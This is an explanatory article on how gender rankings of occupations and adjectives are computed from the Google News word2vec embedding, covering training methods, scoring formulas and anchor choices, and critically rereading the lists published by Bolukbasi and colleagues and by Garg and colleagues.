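# Gendered occupations and adjectives in the Google News word2vec embedding: how the rankings are made and what they measure

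## The Google News embedding and what an association in it is

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word appears. Google published a popular one, trained on news articles. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used it to rank occupations by how strongly each leans towards "she" or "he". "Homemaker" and "nurse" leaned most strongly towards "she", and "maestro" and "skipper" towards "he". Other researchers have ranked personality adjectives in the same way. The scores describe relationships between vectors. Writers often cite the lists as proof of bias, but conclusions about newspapers, nurses or anybody's beliefs need further support.

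### How word2vec learns its vectors

The word2vec program produced the table. It slides a window a few words wide along the text and adjusts its numbers to get better at predicting words from their neighbours. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) averages the vectors of the neighbours and predicts the word in the middle, while skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the middle word. *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* (İrsoy, Benton and Stratos, 2020) uses the sample window "the dog laughed", in which CBOW predicts "dog" from "the" and "laughed", and skip-gram predicts "the" and "laughed" from "dog".

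Comparing every guess with the whole vocabulary would be slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore introduced a shortcut, negative sampling. Each time the program meets a real word in its window, it also draws a few random words as false answers. Each word has two vectors during training, one for its role as a clue and one for its role as an answer. In CBOW, if $v$ is the average of the clue vectors and $u$ is the answer vector of a candidate word, the program computes

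$$\sigma(u \cdot v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u \cdot v}}$$

which is a number between 0 and 1. It then nudges both sets of vectors so that this number rises for the true word and falls for the random ones.

Nobody labels words as female or male during training. Intuitively, if journalists use "nurse" in contexts similar to those of "she", the updates pull the two vectors towards similar positions. Levy and Goldberg share this intuition for skip-gram in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, but say they know of no formal proof.

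The Google News embedding represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers, which is a point in a 300-dimensional space. The designers chose the vector length, and training set the values. No single number stands for gender or anything else a person could name in advance, so researchers who want a gender scale have to build one from words such as "she" and "he".

Before comparing words, researchers usually divide each vector by its own length, so that all vectors have length 1 and differ only in direction. The standard measure of likeness is then cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

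$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). In an invented example with two numbers per vector, "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (1, 0). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for "nurse" and "she", and 0.6 for "nurse" and "he", so "nurse" is close to both pronouns but closer to "she".

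Real values are lower. In a demonstration on Google's *word2vec* project page, the nearest neighbour of "france" is "spain", with a cosine of 0.68.

Scaling a vector to length 1 discards its original length. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, cite theory and experiments in which the squared length of a vector varies with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

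### What Google released

Google says it trained the vectors on part of its Google News dataset, about 100 billion words, and that they cover 3 million words and phrases. The project dates from 30 July 2013, but its page gives no separate date for the vectors. The two papers by Mikolov and colleagues also report experiments on Google's news text, but the corpora were different. The first paper's had about 6 billion tokens, and the second's mostly had one billion words, so the accuracy figures and settings in these papers do not describe the public file.

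To identify phrases, Mikolov and colleagues counted how often two words occur side by side, subtracted a small discount to exclude very rare pairs, and divided the result by the product of the two words' separate counts. Pairs that scored above a threshold became single entries. Without this step, "interior designer" and "guidance counselor", both among the twelve most female occupations in the list by Bolukbasi and colleagues, would not have their own vectors.

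Entries are also case-sensitive. In Google's lookup of the neighbours of "Chinese river", Yangtze_River (0.667) and Yangtze_river (0.598) are separate entries with separate vectors. A score for "nurse" therefore leaves out whatever the program learned from "Nurse" in headlines and at the start of sentences. It seems nobody edited the vocabulary by hand, either. O'Reilly's *Word2Vec from Google News* notes that "a", "and" and "of" are missing although "the" is there, and that "mispelled" and "misspelled" both have entries.

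### Occurring together and sharing contexts

Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, give the usual definitions of two kinds of association between words in a text. First-order association is the tendency of one word to appear in the context of the other, as "she" appears near "nurse" in "she worked as a nurse". Second-order association is the tendency of two words to appear in similar contexts, so that one could replace the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", cities that turn up in the same kinds of sentence. Words that are interchangeable but never used together still end up with similar vectors, as Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*.

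The usual measure of first-order association is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Suppose a text yields a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Nurse" is the word in 1,000 of them, "she" is the neighbour in 10,000 and "he" is the neighbour in 20,000. By chance, "nurse" would be paired with "she" 10 times and with "he" 20 times. If the actual counts are 40 and 20, the PMI of "nurse" with "she" is log 4, about 1.39, and with "he" it is log 1, or 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives a gender score, and the overall frequency of "nurse" cancels out. The score is the logarithm of 4 because "nurse" is four times as common near "she" as near "he", relative to how often each pronoun occurs.

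Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) did this with real text from Wikipedia in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*. Using eight female and eight male words and a window of ten, they found "nurse" about 3.7 times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male ones. Levy and colleagues describe a known weakness of PMI, which is that a rare word can get a very high value if it happens to occur once beside another word.

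Bolukbasi and colleagues object to simple counting because people mention what is unusual and leave the expected unsaid. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is far more frequent than "male quarterback", so counting these phrases would make nursing the more male of the two jobs. The objection holds for those phrases but is weaker against counting in general, since the Wikipedia result is also a first-order count and comes out female. Its wider window and longer list of words, including pronouns, pick up far more than the marked phrase "male nurse".

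The shared contexts that produce a second-order association may have little to do with gender. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and converted the vectors into a form in which each dimension stands for one context word. This let them list the context words that most affect an occupation's score. For "nurse", the words that moved the score most towards female were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina", and those that moved it most towards male were "enlisted", "surgeon", "sergeant", "apprenticed" and "electrician". Most of these words are about work, so an occupation can lean female partly because it appears near other occupations that lean female.

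Rekabsaz and colleagues treat this as measurement error. It is an error if the question is whether writers put "nurse" near "she", but it may be part of the answer if the question is whether "nurse" is used the way female words are. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that second-order measures work better with sparse data, since they can pick up associations through synonyms.

### Skip-gram or CBOW?

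It would be convenient if a gender score in an embedding could be read directly as a ratio of counts. For one kind of embedding there is a theorem close to that. Levy and Goldberg proved that skip-gram with negative sampling, given enough dimensions, arrives at vectors for which

$$w \cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

where $w$ is the vector of a word, $c$ the context vector of a neighbour and $k$ the number of random words per true one. Building on this and on some further assumptions, Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that a word's position along the line from "he" to "she" is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio in the nurse example. They write of the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied as a skip-gram embedding, though their own tests use Wikipedia.

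Sources disagree about whether the Google News vectors were trained with skip-gram or continuous bag-of-words (CBOW). A model repository entry, AlphaNeural's *nlpl_1*, labels them skip-gram. The documentation in Cultural Cartography's *CBOW embeddings trained Google News dataset* reproduces a message in which Mikolov says the training used CBOW, along with the command that ran it. The command sets "-cbow 1", a window of 5, three random words per true one, and a minimum of ten occurrences for a word to get an entry. This is much better evidence than a repository label, so CBOW is very probably right. The confusion is understandable, because Google's page cites the second 2013 paper, which is about skip-gram, for the phrases.

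So the theorem does not cover the Google News embedding. Levy and colleagues note that CBOW cannot easily be expressed in the same form, because it merges all the words of a window into one context vector. The ratio reading may still hold roughly, but the evidence is indirect and does not prove it. İrsoy and colleagues observe that CBOW and skip-gram make very similar updates. In one comparison by Levy and colleagues on Wikipedia, with matched settings, the rankings of word pairs by similarity correlated with human ratings at 0.766 for CBOW and 0.773 for skip-gram.

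İrsoy and colleagues found an error in the official CBOW code, which does not divide one of its updates by the number of words in the window. They tested embeddings trained on Wikipedia and web text, so it is still unclear whether the error affected the Google News vectors.

### The missing corpus

Google published the vectors but not the news articles they were trained on. No score in the Google News embedding can therefore be traced to the sentences behind it, and nobody outside the company can check which newspapers or years the sample covers. With the articles, anyone could count how often "nurse" occurs near "she" and read the sentences to see whether a score comes from hospital reporting, obituaries or a television series. Valentini and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the vectors alone whether two words are associated because they occur together or because they share contexts.

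The loss also hides how statistically certain an association is. In the invented example above, "nurse" occurred 40 times with "she" and 20 times with "he". The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 4 runs from about 2.3 to 6.8, by the formula that Valentini and colleagues give. With a hundred times as many of both occurrences, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would shrink to between 3.8 and 4.2. An embedding gives a single number in either case, without an interval. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that vectors alone cannot establish whether an association is statistically significant, because that depends on counts that only the corpus contains.

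### Association, stereotype, workforce fact and harm

Researchers use "bias" to mean several things that need different evidence. For Ethayarajh and colleagues, a word is biased if its co-occurrence statistics with the two words of a pair such as "male" and "female" differ at all. Both "queen" and "nurse" are biased in this sense, and they say that the definition does not distinguish acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. Durrheim and colleagues start from psychology, where a bias is a subjective preference for one conclusion over others. Because a vector has no preferences, "association" is the safer word for what the table contains, which is a statistical leaning towards one set of gendered words, whatever its cause.

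A stereotype is a belief about women or men that is widely held in a group of people. Showing that people hold one about nurses requires asking them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with crowd workers in the United States. The share of women among working nurses is measured separately, by a census or a labour survey. An accurate report about a ward staffed mostly by women adds to the association of "nurse" with "she" whether or not its writer thinks nursing is women's work. We therefore can't tell from the vectors alone whether the association comes from a stereotype or from the share of women in the job.

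Harm requires someone to end up worse off, so the embedding has to be part of a system that affects people. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a user searches for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 nearly identical student pages. If the search engine uses an embedding in which computing terms lie closer to male names, it may rank John's page above Mary's, even though the pages differ only in the name. Showing that this happens in practice would require knowing whether a real search engine used the vectors this way and measuring how it ranked the pages.

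## How a gender ranking is computed

To rank occupations or adjectives by gender, a researcher draws up a list of candidate words, looks up their vectors, usually scales them to length 1, picks anchor words, scores each candidate, sorts the scores and publishes the top and bottom of the list. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the choices that affect the result come before it.

### Choosing the candidates

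A ranking can only include words that researchers chose to score. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored 327 occupations, some of them phrases. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, started from US census categories and reduced them by hand to 76 single words. "Chemical engineer" and "electrical engineer" both became "engineer", and "interior designer" could not appear. Of the 24 occupations at the two ends of the list by Bolukbasi and colleagues, only "nurse", "librarian", "housekeeper" and "architect" are among the 76. The other 20, including "homemaker" and "maestro", could not appear in a ranking of those 76 words, whatever the formula. A few of the 76, such as "retired", "sales" and "clerical", don't name an occupation.

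Garg and colleagues used two lists of adjectives. The first comes from studies by the psychologists Williams and Best, in which people judged how typical 300 adjectives were of women or men. Garg and colleagues kept the 230 that were common enough in the historical embeddings they also studied. The second list, which supplied the adjectives for their rankings, is longer and comes mostly from a catalogue of 638 personality traits.

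The ranking has to exclude words that are gendered by definition, because finding "businesswoman" at the female end would prove nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues left out occupations whose spelling suggests a gender, and Garg and colleagues left out "fireman" and "mailman". Garg and colleagues were less strict with adjectives. Their longer list contains "masculine", "manly", "boyish", "maternal" and "paternal", although they describe their candidates as not intrinsically gendered.

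Bolukbasi and colleagues screened words more systematically for another purpose, to find those that their bias-removal method should leave unchanged. They collected every word whose dictionary definition contains a term such as "female" or "brother", then went through the results by hand and kept 218. They call the choice partly subjective. "Rabbi", for example, usually refers to a man, but some congregations recognise female rabbis.

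### Finding the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding and kept the words and phrases that had fewer than 20 characters and no capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) applied nearly the same filter but allowed capitals, which left 48,088. So the rule against capitals alone removes more than two fifths of the 50,000 entries.

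The filter determines which candidates have a vector to score. It doesn't change the scores, because each score depends only on the candidate's own vector and the vectors of the anchor words.

Garg and colleagues write that they converted words to lower case, but the Google News embedding is case-sensitive and has separate vectors for "nurse", "Nurse" and "NURSE". A program that converts the whole table ends up with three vectors under one name. It could keep the original vector for "nurse", average all three, or let each entry overwrite the one before, in which case "nurse" might end up with the vector of "NURSE".

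Their description doesn't make clear which of these happened. Garg (2017), in *EmbeddingDynamicStereotypes*, the code repository for the paper, tells users to download the vectors, normalise them, set the parameters and run two scripts, but gives no instruction about capitals. Chan (2022), in *sweater*, a package for the statistics language R, looked up the lower-case words in Google's vectors and reports reproducing Garg and colleagues' occupation figure. This is indirect evidence for the first possibility, but not proof, because Chan gives no word-by-word comparison with the original scores.

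The choice of spelling can matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues scored 230 professions in lower case and again in capitals, using "she" and "he" as anchor words. Agreement between the two spellings on which gender each profession leaned toward was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is safer to look up the lower-case entry and leave the table unchanged. Scoring the other forms separately shows how much the spelling matters. The toolkit Responsibly has a function that generates a word's lower-case, upper-case and title-case forms.

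### Scaling to length 1

Bolukbasi et al. and Garg et al. both normalise their vectors to length 1. Ethayarajh et al. advise against this because their theory treats an embedding as a compressed table of co-occurrence statistics, and one cannot necessarily rebuild that table from normalised vectors.

Without normalisation, a candidate's score is proportional to the length of its vector, so if two vectors point in the same direction and one is 50% longer, its score is 50% higher. The theory behind the advice to leave vectors unscaled covers skip-gram embeddings. The Google News vectors are very probably CBOW, so the case for leaving them unscaled is weaker.

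### Choosing the anchor words

Bolukbasi and colleagues used "she" and "he" for their published list because both words are frequent and have few other meanings. "Man" can also mean humanity, serve as an exclamation ("oh man!") or be a verb ("man the station").

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" compared ten possible anchor pairs by asking crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and for words that reflect gender stereotypes, such as "sewing". For each kind, it kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often, then counted how many were closer to the anchor word of the matching gender. With "she" and "he" as anchors, 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones were. "Herself" and "himself" scored 93% and 89%. "Mary" and "John" scored only 75% on the definitional words, and "female"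 and "male" only 75% on the stereotypical ones. Changing the anchor words can also change the ranking, sometimes enough to reverse which gender an occupation leans toward.

Garg and colleagues used twenty words for each gender. Half of each list is family words such as "aunt" and "nieces", and the rest is pronouns and nouns such as "woman" and "girls". One entry on the female list is "femen", almost certainly a misprint for "females", since "males" is on the male list. Chan's rerun uses "females".

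### One pair of anchor words

Researchers have built the gender scale in three ways, and the simplest takes a single pair. Let $w$ be the vector of a candidate, $s$ that of "she" and $h$ that of "he", all with length 1. The cosine difference is

$$\cos(w,s)-\cos(w,h)=w\cdot s-w\cdot h=w\cdot(s-h)$$

A positive score means that the word is closer to "she" than to "he". When each side has several anchor words, the score is the difference between the average cosines for the two sides. This difference is the core of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017.

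Bolukbasi and colleagues used a projection instead. They drew the gender direction from "he" to "she", scaled it to length 1, and measured how far along it each candidate lies:

$$w\cdot g=\frac{w\cdot(s-h)}{\|s-h\|},\qquad g=\frac{s-h}{\|s-h\|}$$

The two formulas differ only in the division by $\|s-h\|$, which is the same number for every candidate. They therefore always produce the same ranking. Zhang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.61 between "she" and "he", which gives

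$$\|s-h\|=\sqrt{2-2\times0.61}\approx0.883$$

so each projection is about 1.13 times the cosine difference.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). For one pair of anchor words with vectors $x$ and $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{\|x-y\|}$$

This has the same form as the projection, but the vectors keep their original lengths. For several pairs, the first principal component of the differences replaces the fraction, as the section on ten pairs explains.

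Those lengths can reverse a score. Suppose a word has a cosine of 0.45 with "she" and 0.44 with "he". With normalised vectors, it leans slightly female. If the original vector of "he" were 5% longer than that of "she", the comparison would be between 0.45 and 0.462 (0.44 × 1.05), and the word would lean slightly male. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the score from the original vectors the correct one.

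Reversals like this happen in the Google News embedding. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with "she" and "he", and the agreement between RIPA and the cosine difference on which way a profession leans was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a single pair, only the vector lengths can cause such disagreements.

The formulas also produce scores on different scales. Zhang and colleagues scored their 48,088 words with each of the ten pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.053 for the cosine difference and 0.239 for RIPA. A score of 0.10 is therefore nearly two standard deviations for the cosine difference but less than half of one for RIPA, so a published score is hard to interpret without its formula.

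### Ten pairs and the first principal component

One pair may have quirks of its own, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also combined ten. Three are pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two are family words (mother–father and daughter–son), and one is a pair of first names, Mary and John. The other four are female–male, girl–boy, woman–man and gal–guy. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If $f_i$ and $m_i$ are the female and male words of pair $i$, the algorithm subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both its words and then finds the unit vector $g$ that maximises

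$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g\cdot(f_i-m_i)\big)^2$$

The score of a candidate is again $w\cdot g$.

Most standard routines for principal component analysis start by subtracting the mean of their input. If the input is the ten differences ("she" minus "he", "her" minus "his" and so on), that mean is roughly the gender direction, so the routine removes it. Subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its words avoids this problem. The sign of the result is also arbitrary, so one has to flip the direction if "she" scores lower than "he".

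Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any other component. But the differences are far from parallel. Zhang and colleagues found that the average cosine between them was 0.5, compared with 0.00 for differences between random words. If ten unit-length differences all had a cosine of exactly 0.5 with one another, the first component would explain 55% of their variance and each of the other nine would explain 5%. So the differences share a direction, but a large part of the difference between "gal" and "guy" or "Mary" and "John" lies outside it.

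The famous list of occupations uses only "she" and "he" instead of this scale. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for bias with that one pair and used the ten pairs to remove it.

The ten-pair direction does appear in DirectBias, a measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues defined for a whole list of words $N$:

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

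With $c=1$, this is the average absolute value of the scores. With $c=0$, any word with a nonzero component along the gender direction counts as 1. They suggest $c=0$ for settings such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

For the 327 occupations, the paper reports a DirectBias of 0.08 at $c=1$ and concludes that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction. For comparison, a random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so 0.08 is a bit less than double the average expected by chance. The occupation list may also include words that are gendered by definition, since "waitress" and "businessman" appear in another of the paper's rankings, and such words would raise the average.

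Because DirectBias ignores signs, a list in which every word leans male can have the same value as a list split evenly between male-leaning and female-leaning words. The name can also mislead, because Zhang and colleagues use "Direct Bias" for the signed score of a single word.

### Averages of twenty words

Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of their twenty female words to get one vector, $v_f$, and did the same with the male words to get $v_m$. They then compared straight-line distances instead of angles. For a single candidate, the relative norm distance is

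$$\|w-v_m\|-\|w-v_f\|$$

which is positive if the word is closer to the female average. Their published formula adds up these values over a whole list, while their description in words averages the distances. The distinction matters for the total, because a sum grows with the number of candidates, but not for ranking individual words.

Taking the cosine with each average and subtracting gives an alternative version. Chan printed these cosines for all 76 occupations, and a few of them show how closeness and lean differ:

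| Occupation | Cosine with female average | Cosine with male average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.447 | 0.219 | 0.228 |
| librarian | 0.315 | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| housekeeper | 0.461 | 0.321 | 0.141 |
| teacher | 0.357 | 0.268 | 0.089 |
| doctor | 0.339 | 0.341 | −0.002 |
| carpenter | 0.243 | 0.401 | −0.158 |

"Housekeeper" is closer to the female words than "nurse" is, but it ranks lower because it is also fairly close to the male words. "Doctor" is closer to the female words than "librarian" is, yet it has almost no gender lean.

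### A worked example

The same thing happens with one pair of anchor words. In this example, the cosine of 0.61 between "she" and "he" is real, but the other three words are invented. Word A has cosines of 0.30 with "she" and 0.20 with "he". Word B is closer to "she" than word A is, at 0.45, but almost as close to "he", at 0.44. Word C has cosines of 0.45 with "she" and 0.355 with "he".

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
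|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Projection | 0.113 | 0.011 | 0.108 |
| Relative norm distance | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.087 |

The projections are the cosine differences divided by 0.883. A scores ten times as high as B, although B is nearer to "she" and would come first in a list of the nearest neighbours of "she".

The norm distance between two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ is $\sqrt{2-2c}$. A is therefore $\sqrt{1.6}\approx1.265$ from "he" and $\sqrt{1.4}\approx1.183$ from "she", a difference of 0.082. For B the distances are 1.058 and 1.049.

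Word C is there because it changes places. It ranks below A on the cosine difference and above A on the norm distance. The reason is that

$$\|w-h\|-\|w-s\|=\frac{2\,(w\cdot s-w\cdot h)}{\|w-h\|+\|w-s\|}$$

so the norm distance equals twice the cosine difference divided by the sum of the two distances. A word that is close to both anchor words has a smaller sum and gets a small boost. This can only reorder words whose cosine differences are already similar, as those of A and C are.

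In practice, the boost hardly changes the ranking. Garg and colleagues compared the norm and cosine versions on the Google News embedding and found a correlation of 0.998 for both occupations and personality traits. Not every plausible formula agrees this closely. Chan compared the norm distance with a variant that also divides by how much a word's cosines vary from one anchor word to another, and found a correlation of 0.945 in absolute value.

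### Where zero lies

The .998 correlation does not depend on where zero falls on the scale. If a formula added 0.05 to every score, the new scores would still correlate perfectly with the original ones, but some words would switch from leaning male to leaning female.

With one pair of normalised anchor words, the norm distance and the cosine difference are zero for the same words. Averages complicate this, because the average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. For twenty words whose cosines with one another average $\bar c$, the length of the average vector is

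$$\|v\|=\sqrt{\frac{1+19\,\bar c}{20}}$$

The more alike the words are, the longer their average. We can roughly estimate this length for the twenty male words from Chan's output by dividing an occupation's mean cosine with the words by its cosine with their average. The result is 0.66 for "janitor" and 0.65 for "carpenter", well below 1.

If the female and male averages differ in length, the norm distance is zero not where $w\cdot v_f$ and $w\cdot v_m$ are equal but where

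$$w\cdot v_f-w\cdot v_m=\frac{\|v_f\|^2-\|v_m\|^2}{2}$$

Suppose the female average has length 0.70, the male average has length 0.65, and a word has an inner product of 0.20 with both. The mean cosines are equal, so the word is neutral by that measure. But it is 1.011 from the male average and 1.044 from the female average, so its relative norm distance is −0.033. It counts as male only because the twenty female words are more similar to one another than the male words are.

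The cosines with the two averages, 0.286 for the female average and 0.308 for the male one, also conflict with the mean cosines here. Garg and colleagues leave the lengths out of their cosine formula because they treat all vectors as having length 1, but an average has length 1 only if it is rescaled first.

Judging by Chan's figures, vector lengths seem to have a large effect on real totals. The relative norm distances of the 76 occupations add up to −6.34, an average of −0.083, which Chan interprets as an association between occupations and men. Measured by cosine similarity with the average male and female vectors, 49 occupations lean male and 27 lean female, but the mean difference is only −0.015. If every vector had length 1, cosines like these would produce a total of about −0.9, so most of the −6.34 must come from vector lengths. Chan seems to have averaged the anchor vectors without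 normalising them first, so Garg and colleagues' procedure may give a different total.

Uncertainty in the estimated vectors can also bias the distances between them, as *Measuring distances in high dimensional spaces* (2024) explains. The paper deals with comparisons such as the same word in the language of two groups, but the problem may arise here too, because some of the twenty anchor words, such as "nephews", are surely much rarer than "he" and so probably less precisely estimated.

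A shift of the zero point matters more for claims about individual words than for the ranking. Carpenter would still rank as more male than doctor, but doctor, with a cosine difference of −0.002, might no longer lean male. The simplest precaution is to rescale both averages to length 1 before using the norm distance, so that it has the same zero point as the cosine version, and to report which formula produced the scores.

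### Sorting and cutting off

After sorting the scores, Bolukbasi and colleagues printed the twelve occupations at each end, with each group making up under 4% of their 327 occupations. Garg and colleagues usually printed ten words. Neither cut-off depends on the size of the scores, so a ranking would have a "female" end even if every word leaned male, and that end would contain the least male words.

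A list of ranks also doesn't show the gaps between words. When occupations are scored by the difference in Chan's cosines, the first four at the female end are "nurse" (0.228), "midwife" (0.206), "librarian" (0.191) and "housekeeper" (0.141), with a clear drop after the third. At the male end, "carpenter" (−0.158), "mason" (−0.157) and "mechanic" (−0.155) are practically tied, and a tiny change in the vectors could put any of them first. A cut after ten words would include "clerical" (0.075) at the female end and leave out "weaver" (0.071). Printing the scores next to the words, ideally for the whole candidate list, would let readers see these gaps.

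## Reading the published lists word by word

The best-known gender rankings from the Google News embedding are the occupation list by Bolukbasi and colleagues and the occupation and adjective lists by Garg and colleagues. Later writers tend to repeat the entries that make sense and leave out the odder ones. Durrheim and colleagues, for example, mention nurse, librarian and housekeeper on one side and carpenter, mechanic and engineer on the other.

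### The two lists

Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations with "she" and "he" and printed twelve for each end, the most extreme first:

| Rank | "She" end | "He" end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | homemaker | maestro |
| 2 | nurse | skipper |
| 3 | receptionist | protege |
| 4 | librarian | philosopher |
| 5 | socialite | captain |
| 6 | hairdresser | architect |
| 7 | nanny | financier |
| 8 | bookkeeper | warrior |
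| 9 | stylist | broadcaster |
| 10 | housekeeper | magician |
| 11 | interior designer | fighter pilot |
| 12 | guidance counselor | boss |

Garg and colleagues used twenty anchor words for each gender and printed the top ten:

| Rank | Occupations, women | Occupations, men | Adjectives, women | Adjectives, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | carpenter | maternal | honorable |
| 2 | midwife | mechanic | romantic | ascetic |
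| 3 | librarian | mason | submissive | amiable |
| 4 | housekeeper | blacksmith | hysterical | dissolute |
| 5 | dancer | retired | elegant | arrogant |
| 6 | teacher | architect | caring | erratic |
| 7 | cashier | engineer | delicate | heroic |
| 8 | student | mathematician | superficial | boyish |
| 9 | designer | shoemaker | neurotic | fanatical |
| 10 | weaver | physicist | attractive | aimless |

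These top tens appear, without scores, in the appendix of the 2017 preprint. They are not in the main text of the 2018 version in the journal *PNAS*, where Garg and colleagues label eight occupations on a scatter plot and mention "honorable" and "submissive" as examples. A citation for the full lists should therefore point to the preprint.

### Sorting the occupations

The two lists share four words, so together they contain 40 different occupations. Neither paper groups them by likely cause, so the grouping below relies on common knowledge about the jobs and the words. Several words would fit in more than one row.

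| Kind of entry | Female end | Male end |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that mostly women or mostly men do | nurse, receptionist, librarian, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer, guidance counselor, dancer, teacher, cashier | carpenter, mechanic, blacksmith, shoemaker, engineer, architect, mathematician, physicist, philosopher, financier, fighter pilot, magician |
| Words with a gendered form | midwife | maestro, protege |
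| Words with another common sense or use | designer | skipper, captain, boss, mason, broadcaster |
| Not a paid occupation | homemaker, socialite, student | warrior, retired |
| No evident explanation | weaver | |

The top row holds 25 of the 40 entries, and the scores loosely track the share of women in the US workforce. These entries can be explained without a stereotype, although one may well contribute.

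Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "nursing" can mean the profession, which they treat as gender-neutral, or breastfeeding. The verb "nurse" has the same two senses, so part of the word's female score may come from text about breastfeeding. The vector mixes the two senses, so we can't tell how large that part is.

**Gendered forms.** Both studies tried to leave out occupations whose spelling shows a gender, but some slipped through. "Midwife" contains "wife". "Maestro" and "protege" are loanwords with masculine endings, and writers who follow the original grammar call a woman a "maestra" or a "protegee". The embedding seems to pick up such endings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program search for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do, and one of the pairs it found was "blonde" and "blond". Masculine endings may be part of the reason "maestro" and "protege" rank first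 and third. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by scoring the feminine forms as well.

"Homemaker," the most female occupation on Bolukbasi and colleagues' list, is a related case. They count it as neutral, but it is a substitute for "housewife," which they count as female by definition and would have excluded.

The extent of the exclusions is also unclear. *Exploring Fairness and Bias in Algorithms and Word Embedding* (Sosnick, 2017), a student thesis, prints 319 of the occupation words that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. They include "nun", "maid", "ballerina" and "registered nurse", none of which is among the published twelve. The first three are also on Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of words that are gendered by definition. Either these four words scored lower than "guidance counselor", which would be surprising, or somebody removed them by a rule that covered more than spelling.

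**Other senses.** Few people work as skippers or maestros, but these words have other uses in news reports. A "skipper" or "captain" is often the captain of a cricket or football team, British newspapers call a football manager a "boss", and "maestro" is praise for a gifted player. Newspapers cover men's sport far more than women's, so these words would often occur in passages full of "he". This is conjecture without the articles used to train the embedding, but one measurement by Bolukbasi and colleagues fits it.

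They ranked the occupations along a line from "softball" to "football", and "maestro" was among the five words at the football end. They then asked how much of a word's similarity to a sport comes from gender. If $w_\perp$ is the vector $w$ without its component along the gender direction, the gender share of the similarity between $w$ and $v$ is

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

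The fraction inside the numerator is the cosine that remains after removing gender from both vectors, so $\beta$ is the proportion of the original cosine that disappears. It is 2% for "footballer" and "football", 42% for "maestro" and "football", and 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that gender largely explains why "maestro" is close to "football", but more than half of that similarity has some other source, and the sporting use of "maestro" is an obvious candidate.

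"Maestro" is extreme on other scales too. When Sosnick ranked the occupations between words for straight and words for gay people, "maestro" came first at the straight end. It was also in the top ten on two scales for race. Sosnick treats such results as bias in the embedding. A more mundane explanation for the "straight" result is that "straight" in news text mostly occurs in phrases such as "third straight win". If a word is extreme for gender, race and sexual orientation, its scores are probably due in part to the topics it appears with.

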